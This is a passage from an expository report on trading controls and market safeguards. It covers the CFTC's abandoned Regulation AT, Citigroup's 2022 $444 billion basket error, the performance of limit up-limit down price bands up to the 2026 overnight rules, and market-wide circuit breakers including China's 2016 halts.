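The CFTC tried to introduce similarly detailed requirements for US futures markets. Its Regulation AT ("automated trading"), proposed in November 2015, covered risk controls, testing and compliance reports. It would also have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC for the first time and to let officials inspect their source code on request.

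Many in the industry objected to the rule. The futures industry body FIA called the documentation, reporting and testing duties unnecessary and burdensome, according to DSG's (2016) summary of comment letters. Nasdaq and the derivatives association ISDA thought the rule covered too many people. Another commenter wanted it to apply only to those who traded enough to cause a major disruption, whether they entered orders by hand or by computer. That suggestion has some merit because a small firm with a slow program may pose less danger than a large firm with a careless trader.

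After a public meeting in June 2016, several trade associations asked the CFTC to adopt the risk controls in its proposed Regulation AT first and handle the rest separately, according to a second summary by DSG (2016). One proposal was to drop the source code provision and finish the less controversial parts. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and adopted three general principles for futures exchanges. Each exchange may choose its own methods, but it must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

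The letters suggest that Regulation AT failed because it tied widely accepted controls to disputed ones, though they do not show what finally decided the CFTC. Even its critics were willing to discuss limits on orders, but source code was disputed because a trading firm's code contains the strategies it makes money from, and a leak could destroy their value. The 2020 principles avoided that dispute but left regulators with less to measure a particular firm against.

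### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company faced several controls and clicked past those that could be overridden. The main accounts are the 2024 *Final Notices* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

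The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The tool that could have built the list of shares was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader used the order system directly. That system had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of the share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

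One field multiplied the number of units by the index price, which should have exposed the error. But it was a public holiday in Britain and the price data had not arrived, so the system used a default price of minus 1. The field displayed minus 58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields gave the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader could override the 646 that came from soft limits, but not the 65 that came from hard limits. The window let the trader either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and the trader overrode them without reading the whole list. Another window then showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader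 clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

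Automatic controls therefore blocked $255 billion, or 57 percent of the basket, from reaching the market. They let the rest through because the hard limits applied to each order separately, allowing any order worth up to $2 billion and covering no more than 200 million shares. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have stopped the whole basket.

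The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which kept most of the remaining orders out of the market. Even so, an index of continental European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes. Citigroup also had a control that suspended orders in a share once its price had moved too far, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

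The staff responsible for monitoring the algorithm did not stop it. The usual team was on scheduled leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, the covering team called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. A separate team, whose system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trading had ended.

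The trader found the mistake on a risk screen, which at 9:07 showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it had bought, and the figure was growing. The trader had expected a net purchase of over $1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after they had begun to trade. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The episode is the clearest case here of a person overriding a control and causing the harm it was meant to prevent. A person also ended it by cancelling after 14 minutes, which would have been of little use if the algorithm had tried to sell everything immediately instead of slowly. The design of the warnings is partly to blame, because a trader who regularly sees long lists of minor warnings may learn to dismiss them, but it does not explain why the trader accepted a final total of $196 billion.

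The PRA described an earlier case in which Citigroup's staff had worked around a limit at an exchange. In May 2018 a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, and they split it into two smaller orders. The first was for 2 million shares with no price limit, and it reached the closing auction without a matching sale. The order pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

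In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling early. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but never followed an order through all of them, a test that might have revealed how a mistake could pass from one to the next.

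Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5 percent. The new basket limit is still about 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A mistake that turned a $58 million sale into a $3 billion one could stay under that limit, though the lower limit on single orders might block some of the orders.

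### What supervisors have found since

The broadest recent evidence comes from the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on their own servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small trades that staff watched closely. The FCA thought the firms' assessments of their own compliance had improved since its 2018 review.

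Testing was more uneven. Some firms replayed periods of severe market stress and added new ones as they occurred. Others used simple simulations that covered few situations, or had no written testing policy. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the pre-trade and post-trade controls, which could matter a great deal when someone must decide quickly whether to change or override one.

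The FCA did not report separately on kill switches. It worked mainly from the firms' self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, followed by requests for data and meetings. These sources are good evidence that firms have controls, but weaker evidence of how the controls would perform in an emergency. Knight's compliance department had also listed its controls and confirmed that they worked. A more demanding test would send a flood of faulty orders to a practice system without warning staff, and measure how long they take to stop it.

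In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends that brokers test their financial controls periodically, as a basis for the chief executive's annual certification. A 2016 rule also requires people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register with FINRA, so the traders who use the algorithms are no longer solely responsible for them.

The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback and asked two of them for attestations, or formal confirmations that they had made the required improvements (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

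## How the price bands have performed, from August 2015 to overnight trading

When the SEC approved the price bands in 2012, it expected fewer pauses than under the 2010 single-share rule and fewer trades at absurd prices for exchanges to cancel. Two SEC economists, Moise and Flaherty (2017), tested both expectations against the exchanges' records in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. They studied two periods: 3 June to 2 August 2013, when the bands covered only tier 1 shares in the middle of the day, and 12 May to 29 August 2014, when they covered every share all day. They compared these with the four months before the bands began, when the 2010 pauses were in force.

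| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses a day, 2010 rule (December 2012 to April 2013) | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Pauses a day, price bands (May to August 2014) | 0.21 | 29.19 |
| Limit states, May to August 2014 | 181 | 962,919 |
| Straddle states, May to August 2014 | 302 | 2,073,497 |
| Pauses in 2014 after which the price soon returned to its earlier range | 87 percent | 46 percent |

Pauses in the shares of large companies fell by about half. In tier 2 they rose from one every two days to 29 a day, and Moise and Flaherty offer two explanations for the increase. First, many small shares did not trade at the opening, so the processor used the midpoint between the opening bid and offer as the first reference price. If a share had closed at $9 and opened with one bid at $8 and one offer at $20, its reference price would be $14. The opening band was 20 percent, double its usual width, so nobody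 could trade the share below $11.20. Second, the new bands were narrower than the thresholds of the old pause, especially for tier 2. More than a third of tier 2 pauses came in the five minutes after the opening band halved at 9:45 a.m.

After most tier 1 pauses, the price returned to its earlier range within a minute of reopening. Of the tier 2 pauses, 53 percent were in shares that had barely traded just beforehand, and prices also reversed after nearly all the rest. So the typical pause followed a brief shortage of bids or offers rather than news about the company. Moise and Flaherty treat this as evidence against the 15-second limit state, which was supposed to resolve such shortages without a pause. Another interpretation is that the pauses brought prices back. The figures are not enough to choose between the two, because nobody knows what those shares would have done with a 30-second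 limit state or no pause.

In the summer of 2014, more than 4,000 straddle states in tier 2 lasted over half an hour, but according to the exchanges' data, staff never used their power to pause trading in such shares in either period.

### Did the bands reduce cancelled trades?

Moise and Flaherty found that the average number of cancelled trades was higher in both tiers once the bands covered the whole day than under the old pauses. The share of all trades that were cancelled stayed at 0.0011 percent in tier 1 and fell slightly in tier 2, from 0.0018 to 0.0015 percent.

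One reason is that a trade inside the band can still count as clearly erroneous. A $100 share in tier 1 may trade down to $95, but under the exchanges' guideline a trade more than 3 percent from the normal price is an error. A sale at $96 is therefore allowed when it happens but can be cancelled afterwards. Tier 2 shares above $25 have the same gap, with a 10 percent band and a guideline of 5 percent or less.

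The study covers two summers and compares before with after, so it cannot separate the effect of the bands from other changes in the market. Its count of cancelled trades includes some that brokers or exchanges cancelled for reasons other than price and misses some clear errors.

Other work was more favourable. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price swings were rarer under the bands than before any single-share rule existed, and found some evidence that the bands improved on the 2010 pauses. The exchanges' assessment of 2015 reported fewer cancellations, but it counted all the cancelled trades in one share on one day as a single event, even if there were 500 of them. Moise and Flaherty counted each trade separately.

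In its 2019 order making the plan permanent, the SEC sided with the favourable studies. It thought bad opening reference prices might explain the poor tier 2 results, since Moise and Flaherty's data predated the July 2016 amendment that replaced the midpoint with the previous day's close. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, found that pauses fell by more than 75 percent after that change, with the largest drops in tier 2 and in the first half hour. The SEC's explanation works well for pauses but less well for cancelled trades, because the mismatch between bands and guidelines had nothing to do with the opening.

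### The counts for 2024 and 2025

The plan's members now publish figures every year. The table compares the averages in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) with the same averages calculated from Moise and Flaherty's counts. The exchanges may have recorded events differently in the two data sets, so only large differences mean much.

| Average per trading day | May to August 2014 | 2024 | 2025 |
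|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 12,347 | 300 | 389 |
| Trading pauses | 29 | 35 | 43 |
| Straddle states | 26,587 | 3,516 | 4,154 |

Limit states are about one-thirtieth as common as they were in 2014, but pauses are more common. About one limit state in 400 ended in a pause in 2014, compared with one in nine in 2025. Limit states that clear within a second or two have largely disappeared. There were 10,763 pauses in 2025, 22.5 percent more than in 2024, and about 65 percent of them were in ordinary tier 2 shares priced at $3 or more. The thousand or so large-company shares in tier 1 had roughly two pauses a week in total.

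The committee concluded, on thin evidence, that the bands need no recalibration. Its members run the plan, and they mostly compare one year's counts with the previous year's. More pauses could mean that the bands are too tight or that prices moved more. In ordinary tier 2 shares, where most pauses happen, average quote volatility fell by 1 percent, while it rose by 17 to 22 percent in every other category. Midday pauses in the main price group of those tier 2 shares still rose by 30 percent, and the committee did not explain why.

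The committee also gives straddle states little weight because it sees them as a sign of wide quotes in the first minutes of trading. They occur at a much higher rate then, but by the committee's own figures, 59 percent of those in 2025 came after 9:45 a.m. and before the last 25 minutes of the day.

### 24 August 2015

We can learn little from averages like these about a day such as 6 May 2010. The first comparable day was Monday 24 August 2015. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund company BlackRock, called it the first true opportunity to assess the post-crash reforms.

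Share prices fell steeply in Asia before US markets opened on August 24, 2015. US index futures hit their own daily price limit before the New York opening, and sell orders piled up for 9:30, according to *ETFs* (2016), a retrospective by WisdomTree, which sells exchange-traded funds. The Dow dropped by almost 1,100 points soon after the bell. The SEC staff's study counted 1,278 trading pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in only 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds, an average of more than three pauses each. About 80 percent of such products had none.

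The prices of exchange-traded funds were hit hardest. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, told an advisory committee that some had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Even SPY and IVV, two very large funds that hold the same S&P 500 shares, diverged in price.

Arbitrage normally prevents this. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100 a share and the fund trades at $75. A market maker buys the fund at $75 and sells the underlying shares short for $100. It then exchanges the fund shares for the underlying shares with the fund company, and uses those to close the short sale. It earns $25 a share, and its buying pushes the fund's price back up.

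To do this a market maker has to know what the holdings are worth, be able to sell them or something similar, and expect to get out of the position. On 24 August all of that was in doubt:

- Nearly half of the shares that the funds held did not open on time at NYSE, whose own safeguards delayed them, so the holdings had no current price.
- The usual substitute, index futures, had already hit a limit before the open.
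- Pauses kept interrupting the funds themselves and some of the shares in them.
- Options offered little help. When a fund pauses, its options pause too, and a staff memo from the SEC on an outside analysis reported that options on paused funds went longer without firm quotes even after allowing for that. Spreads on SPY options were 12 times their average over the next four days.

Many market makers stopped arbitraging funds that hold US shares because they lacked the data they needed, according to an analysis published by Hedge Fund Alpha. The analysis added that the bands were designed for trouble in one security, such as a typing error or company news, and not for hundreds of pauses at once. CME had raised a similar concern before the plan was approved.

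Late openings cannot be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews noted that the main fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq-listed share opened on schedule. The volume of selling was enormous, and a fund can run out of bids even when its holdings have prices.

### How pauses slowed the recovery

A price band restrains a rise as well as a fall, and WisdomTree pointed out that pauses interrupted funds on the way back up as well as on the way down. In the example, the fund reopens at $75 after a pause while its holdings are worth $100. Its new reference price is $75, so with a 5 percent band nobody may pay more than $78.75. Buyers bid $78.75, no one wants to sell that cheaply, and after 15 seconds the fund pauses again. If each auction then reopens it near the top of the previous band, the price moves like this:

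| Reopening after | Price | Highest price allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First pause | $75.00 | $78.75 |
| Second | $78.75 | $82.69 |
| Third | $82.69 | $86.82 |
| Fourth | $86.82 | $91.16 |
| Fifth | $91.16 | $95.72 |
| Sixth | $95.72 | $100.51 |

After the first reopening, it takes five more pauses, totaling 25 minutes, before anyone can pay $100 for a fund worth $100. Anyone who sells between pauses gets less than the fund is worth, and a market maker who buys may be unable to sell a minute later because trading has paused again. An auction with many participants could have set the price at $100 immediately. But the exchanges ran their auctions by different rules, and if other venues resumed trading without an auction, the old reference price applied again, however outdated it was. ICI, the fund companies' association, thought this lack of coordination might have added to the day's volatility.

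In November 2017 the plan's twelfth and thirteenth amendments made other venues wait for the main exchange's auction, and the exchanges harmonised the price limits for those auctions. If the fund pauses at its upper band of $78.75 under the new rules, the auction price can first rise to $82.69, and each five-minute extension raises that limit by another $3.94. If buyers keep outnumbering sellers, the limit passes $100 after five extensions, for a total wait of 30 minutes. The changes gather all the orders in one place and prevent trades at $80 or $87 during the wait, but they do not bring the price back any faster.

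The exchanges told the SEC that prices had been steadier after reopenings since then, and that the process had worked in the volatile markets of February 2018. They acknowledged that nothing like 24 August had happened in the meantime. The changes are a sensible response to what went wrong, but they had not been tested on a morning with over a thousand pauses when the SEC made the plan permanent in 2019.

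### Faults in the machinery, 2013 to 2024

The bands also rely on exchanges' and processors' computers, which can fail even though Regulation SCI requires their operators to test and monitor them. On 22 August 2013, four months after the bands began, trading in Nasdaq-listed shares froze. NYSE Arca had connected to and disconnected from the processor more than 20 times, and each attempt used a significant part of the processor's resources, according to Protos' *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca to start 23/5 trading next week*.

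On 24 January 2023, a fault at NYSE caused its main system to start the day as if trading were already under way. It skipped the opening auctions in more than 250 securities, including shares of some of the largest US companies. Orders that would have been matched in one large auction went to nearly empty order books instead, and prices jumped several percent in seconds with no news. The auction also normally supplies the day's first reference price, so the bands lost their usual starting point. Trading in many of the shares then paused, as designed, because of price moves the exchange's fault had caused.

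Traders noticed the problem at once, and NYSE traced it the same day to a manual error in its disaster recovery set-up. Press reports said an employee had not properly shut down the backup system. NYSE cancelled thousands of trades and let firms claim for losses, and the next morning's auctions ran normally.

For almost an hour after the open on 3 June 2024, the processor for NYSE-listed shares published faulty price bands. Trading paused in around 40 stocks, and Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which had closed at about $627,000, appeared to trade at $185.10, a fall of more than 99.9 percent. A correct band would have prevented this, since even at tier 2's 10 percent the lowest permitted price would have been around $564,000.

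Berkshire's $185 price was obviously wrong, even without a monitoring system. The processor's operators suspected a new software release and moved to a second data centre that was still running the previous version, which ended the fault. Knight's staff had also gone back to older code in 2012, but that code contained the fault, so going back to it made the problem worse. NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades made at or below $603,718.30 in the minute of the collapse. That threshold is 3 percent below $622,390, which matches the guideline for shares above $50.

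In both cases, people cancelled trades at absurd prices, but only after the trades had gone through. The 2024 fault exposes a bigger weakness in the plan. Every venue takes its bands from the processor, so one faulty calculation reached them all.

### Bands for the night

In 2026 the exchanges had to decide what protection to offer during overnight trading. Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe's EDGX exchange, MEMX and 24X planned to open from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. New York time, Sunday to Thursday nights, according to Hindustan Times' *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* (2026). With the existing early and late sessions, that would leave one hour a day without trading.

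The private trading venues that already traded overnight handled 0.9 percent of US share volume in August 2026, but their average daily volume had more than quadrupled in a year, according to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*. About 80 percent of overnight volume comes from the Asia-Pacific region, and nearly half from South Korea, according to the finance professor Bidisha Chakrabarty, cited in Gupta's *Nasdaq, NYSE to begin 23-hour US stock trading on December 6*. Chakrabarty also said that the gap between bids and offers has historically been about three times as wide overnight as during the day.

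The SEC approved the plan's 27th amendment on 5 August 2026. The 2011 proposal had drawn 18 comment letters, and this one drew none. The rules are much simpler than the daytime ones:

- **Reference prices.** There are two, the day's official closing price and the last ordinary-sized trade by 7:45 p.m.
- **Width.** The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. Leveraged funds get a multiple of that.
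- **Minimum.** Each band must be at least $3 away from its reference price, or $1 if the share closed below $1.
- **Movement.** The bands stay where they are all night.
- **Pauses.** No limit state starts a clock, and no pause is automatic. Venues must keep trades and displayed prices inside the bands.
- **Halts.** A share's main exchange may halt it if it judges that necessary. The share then stays closed for the rest of the session.

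Some examples for a share that closed at $50, followed by one at $5:

| Case | Last trade by 7:45 p.m. | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 share, no news | $50.00 | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| $50 share, good results after the close | $54.00 | $40.00 | $64.80 |
| $50 share, bad results after the close | $42.00 | $33.60 | $60.00 |
| $50 fund that triples an index's daily moves | $50.00 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
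| $5 share, no news | $5.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |

Suppose someone sends a large order to sell a $50 share at 2:00 a.m. on a night without news. In the daytime, the price of a tier 1 share with a $50 reference price would stop falling at $47.50, and trading might then pause. Overnight, the same order can fill against every bid down to $40, and trading continues. The seller must have set a limit price that low, because Nasdaq and NYSE Arca do not accept market orders overnight. Low-priced shares have even less protection, because minimum band widths override the 20 percent rule for shares below $15. A share at $3 or less has no price floor, because its lower band is zero or negative.

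The opposite problem arises when the news is real. If another company offers $80 a share for the $50 company at midnight, nobody can pay more than $60 until 4:00 a.m., and a shareholder who has not heard about the offer might sell at $60. Staff at the main exchange could prevent that by halting the share, but then it could not trade for the rest of the night. After 4:00 there are no bands until the regular session begins at 9:30. The exchanges chose to end the overnight bands at 4:00 because companies often publish results before the market opens.

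### Why the exchanges left out the pause

Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), filed for all the members, gives their reasons. A daytime pause ends in an auction, and they doubted that enough people would be trading at night for a useful one. The private venues already used fixed 20 percent bands and rejected orders outside them, so traders knew the system. Because the processors were busy with other changes, each main exchange calculates the overnight bands instead.

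The members expected the bands to matter very rarely. In data from Blue Ocean, one of the overnight venues, the bands would have affected an average of 0.6 exchange-traded products, 0.4 other shares and no S&P 500 shares a day, accounting for less than 0.1 percent of volume. Blue Ocean rejects orders 20 percent or more from its reference price, so the analysis had to use trades near 18 percent as a stand-in and could not include the rejected orders. The figures also describe a small market before the large exchanges joined it. They support the claim that the bands will seldom block a fair price. The bands will also seldom protect traders from bad overnight prices, because most of those will be less than 20 percent from the reference price.

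At night, people make every decision to halt trading in a share. The main exchange has, in Nasdaq's words, "the authority, but not the obligation" to call a halt, for instance when orders keep arriving outside the bands. Exchange staff are used to halting shares for company news, but less used to doing so because of a price pattern alone. The power to halt trading in straddle states has gone unused, which suggests that exchanges may not readily use this one either. A halt that lasts until morning is also more disruptive than a five-minute pause, which gives staff a reason to wait.

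The overnight bands had no record as of 2 December 2026. Overnight trading was still four days from starting, according to Marketplace's *Why are exchanges moving to 23-hour-a-day trading?* (2026). The first official figures are due in the plan's quarterly report on January to March 2027. The exchanges intend to use such data to propose a second version of the bands in time for the last quarter of 2027. In that version, the bands would probably move during the night and be narrower for some shares, and the processors would calculate them.

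## Market-wide halts: the 2012 thresholds, China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

Price bands limit how far a single share can move, but a fall in nearly every share at once needs a different rule. When the SEC approved the bands in May 2012, it also approved new thresholds for market-wide halts. They use the S&P 500 and count from its previous close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level if it closed at 5,000 | Reached before 3:25 p.m. | Reached at 3:25 p.m. or later |
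|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day. If the index falls to 4,650 at 10:00 a.m., trading stops until 10:15, and a later fall through the same level does not trigger another halt.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from trading firms, describes the halt as almost entirely automatic. Before the open, the securities information processor calculates the three index levels. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new value of the S&P 500 every second. When the index reaches one of these levels, the processor sends a message, and each main exchange halts the shares it lists. After 15 minutes the main exchanges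 reopen their shares by auction, and other venues wait for a share's new price band before trading it.

### Why the exchanges changed the rule

*Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2012), the SEC order that approved the new thresholds, gives the exchanges' reasons for replacing the old ones of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The exchanges lowered the percentages because the old ones had not halted trading on 6 May 2010. They replaced the Dow with the S&P 500 because 500 companies represent the market better than 30. E-mini futures and the SPY fund also track the S&P 500, which makes it easier to halt shares, futures and funds together. The trigger levels are now recalculated every day, whereas the old ones could become outdated over a quarter.

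The halts became shorter because firms could now assess a fall and send new orders much faster than in 1998, when a halt could last two hours. Shorter halts also allowed a later cut-off. Under the old rule, a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. did not stop trading. The new cut-off is 3:25, and a halt that begins just before then ends just before 3:40, which leaves 20 minutes for a normal close.

The SEC expected halts to become more frequent but remain rare. Market declines since 1962 would have reached the new 7 percent threshold on 13 days, or about once every four years.

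Eight commenters sent ten letters, and most supported the main changes. CME, the Managed Funds Association and SIFMA objected that the market could fall almost 20 percent after 3:25 without a halt. They wanted a 13 percent fall after that time to end trading for the day. NYSE replied that late halts would disrupt the close, and the SEC noted that under the old rule, too, only a 20 percent fall could stop trading late in the day. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, wanted to keep the first threshold at 10 percent and add a trigger based on speed, like the one for single shares. SIFMA proposed a halt whenever enough S&P 500 shares had paused or were stuck at their lower bands, since the index would then be hard to calculate. The exchanges thought it was too early to design such a trigger before seeing how the bands worked.

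### Would the new rule have stopped the Flash Crash?

The 2012 thresholds would have halted trading on 6 May 2010. They require a halt if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent before 3:25 p.m. The index was down about 8.6 percent at its low that day, slightly less than the Dow, and the low came well before that cutoff.

But the halt would have come only near the end of the S&P 500's fall. According to White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules*, the Dow was down more than 300 points at 2:42 and almost 1,000 at 2:47. A 7 percent fall in the Dow was about 760 points. At a steady pace, the Dow would have fallen that far soon after 2:45, and the S&P 500 would have fallen 7 percent at about the same time or slightly later. The halt would therefore have started around the time of CME's five-second pause in the E-mini and lasted until about 3:00.

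A halt could still have helped. Many of the worst trades in single shares came after the E-mini had started to recover, and a halt would have kept those market orders from executing against the one-cent bids. Market makers who had withdrawn to check their data would have had 15 minutes to do it. But the halt would also have interrupted a recovery that was nearly complete by shortly after 3:00. The result is also weak evidence for the choice of 7 percent, because the exchanges picked the new thresholds with that afternoon in mind.

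### Why traders might sell before a halt

Economists had tried to explain the magnet effect, a rush toward the threshold, before trading firms reported one in October 1997. According to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), Subrahmanyam (1994) argued that people who have to trade will bring their orders forward if they may be unable to trade later. They then trade when there is less liquidity, and prices move more.

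A simplified example, which is not Subrahmanyam's own model, brings out the trade-off. A fund must sell N shares and can sell some now and the rest later. Selling q shares at one time lowers the price it receives by λq. With probability p, a halt comes first and prevents the later sale, and each unsold share then costs the fund c, perhaps because it needs the cash to pay investors who are leaving. If the fund sells q shares now, its expected cost is:

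λq² + (1 − p) × λ(N − q)² + p × c(N − q)

Suppose the fund has N = 100,000 shares, selling them all at once would lower the price by $1, and each share it gets stuck with costs it $2. The fund then loses the least by selling N ÷ (2 − p) shares now.

| Chance of a halt | Shares sold now | Price falls now by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50 cents |
| 20 percent | 55,556 | 56 cents |
| 50 percent | 66,667 | 67 cents |
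| 80 percent | 83,333 | 83 cents |

The fund sells more as a halt becomes more likely, even though it has learned nothing new about the companies it owns. Its selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a halt and gives everyone else a reason to sell early too.

The result depends on how much the fund loses by being unable to sell during a halt. If it loses less than $1 a share in this example, it does best to sell fewer than 50,000 shares now and wait. A halt that ends the trading day could therefore cause a rush to sell, while a halt of a few minutes could lead traders to hold back.

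### How the threat of a closure lowers prices

Chen and colleagues showed that a magnet effect can arise even if nobody is forced to sell. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. This is safe while the market is open, because the optimists can sell as prices fall. They cannot sell once it closes, and a large enough fall would then leave them owing more than they own, so no optimist will hold shares with borrowed money through a closure.

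Somebody has to hold the shares they sell, and only the pessimists are left. While the market is open, the price is a weighted average of what the two groups think a share is worth. If A is the optimists' valuation, B is the pessimists' and w is the optimists' share of all wealth, then:

- Price with no halt in prospect = 1 ÷ (w/A + (1 − w)/B)
- Price when the market closes = the lower of A and B

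If the optimists value a share at $100, the pessimists value it at $98, and the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth, the normal price is $99.80. When trading halts, the price is $98, a drop of 1.8 percent without any news. As the market nears the threshold, the optimists start repaying their loans early, and the price falls toward $98 before the halt begins.

The effect is larger when there are few pessimists. If each group owned half the wealth, the normal price would be about $98.99, and the drop would be only 1 percent.

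In their main calculation, the economists assumed a 5 percent threshold and dividends with a daily volatility, or typical variation, of 3 percent. A quarter of the way through the day, the volatility of the share price reaches 6 percent at the threshold, almost double what it would be without the rule. Three-quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5 percent, because a closure then is shorter. The price just before a halt is also lower than it would be without the rule, by up to 1.2 percent early in the day and up to 0.3 percent late in the day.

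Two of these assumptions limit how well the model applies to a 7 percent halt in the United States. In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, which under the US rule happens only at 20 percent. The model also assumes a 5 percent threshold and 3 percent volatility, so the threshold is less than two typical daily moves away. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved an average of 0.7 percent a day, so a 7 percent threshold was ten such moves away.

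The model gives regulators a reason not to choose a threshold from old data. If they count how often prices fell 5 percent before there was a rule, they will underestimate how often prices will fall that far once the rule exists. Halts also have benefits in the model, because a tight threshold makes the largest daily price ranges less common and a closure keeps people with mistaken beliefs from betting further on them. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) concluded in the published version, written with Hao Xing, that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall.

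### Why a pause might bring buyers back

The argument for halts starts from the fact that traders have different information. Greenwald and Stein (1991) argued that a halt can make more information available to traders and so improve how shares are allocated among them. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that halts tend to look more beneficial in models that include these differences in information.

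If a pension fund thinks a share is worth $95 and sees it trading at $88 during a crash, it would like to buy. But the price is changing so fast that its order might trade at $97, and the fund cannot tell whether sellers know something it does not. So it waits, and the price keeps falling for lack of buyers. During a halt, the fund can look for news and enter an order at $94, which the reopening auction combines with everyone else's. The firms that left the market on 6 May 2010 behaved much like this fund, and many returned once they had checked their data.

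Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compared such falls to bank runs. Investors may sell only because they fear that others will sell first, so a price can collapse without bad news. A halt can stop the run by giving investors time to learn that nothing has happened. But it may also start one, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins.

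Both arguments can be true, because the pension fund benefits after trading stops and the magnet effect does harm before it stops. Which matters more depends largely on how far away the threshold is and how long people expect to be unable to trade.

### China's four days in January 2016

After a turbulent fall in share prices in 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a market-wide halt based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 percent fall from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day.

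The rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. That day the index fell 5 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after it resumed, the index was down 7 percent and the market closed. The index next reached both thresholds on Thursday 7 January, when the whole session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The commission suspended the rule the same day.

The timing fits the magnet effect well. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would lock them in until the next day. New York's second halt in October 1997 had followed the same pattern.

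In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li found evidence of the magnet effect in detailed index and share prices from the Chinese halts. They also studied how it interacted with China's existing limits on daily moves in individual share prices. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examined price discovery, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days of the halts and found that the halts had failed.

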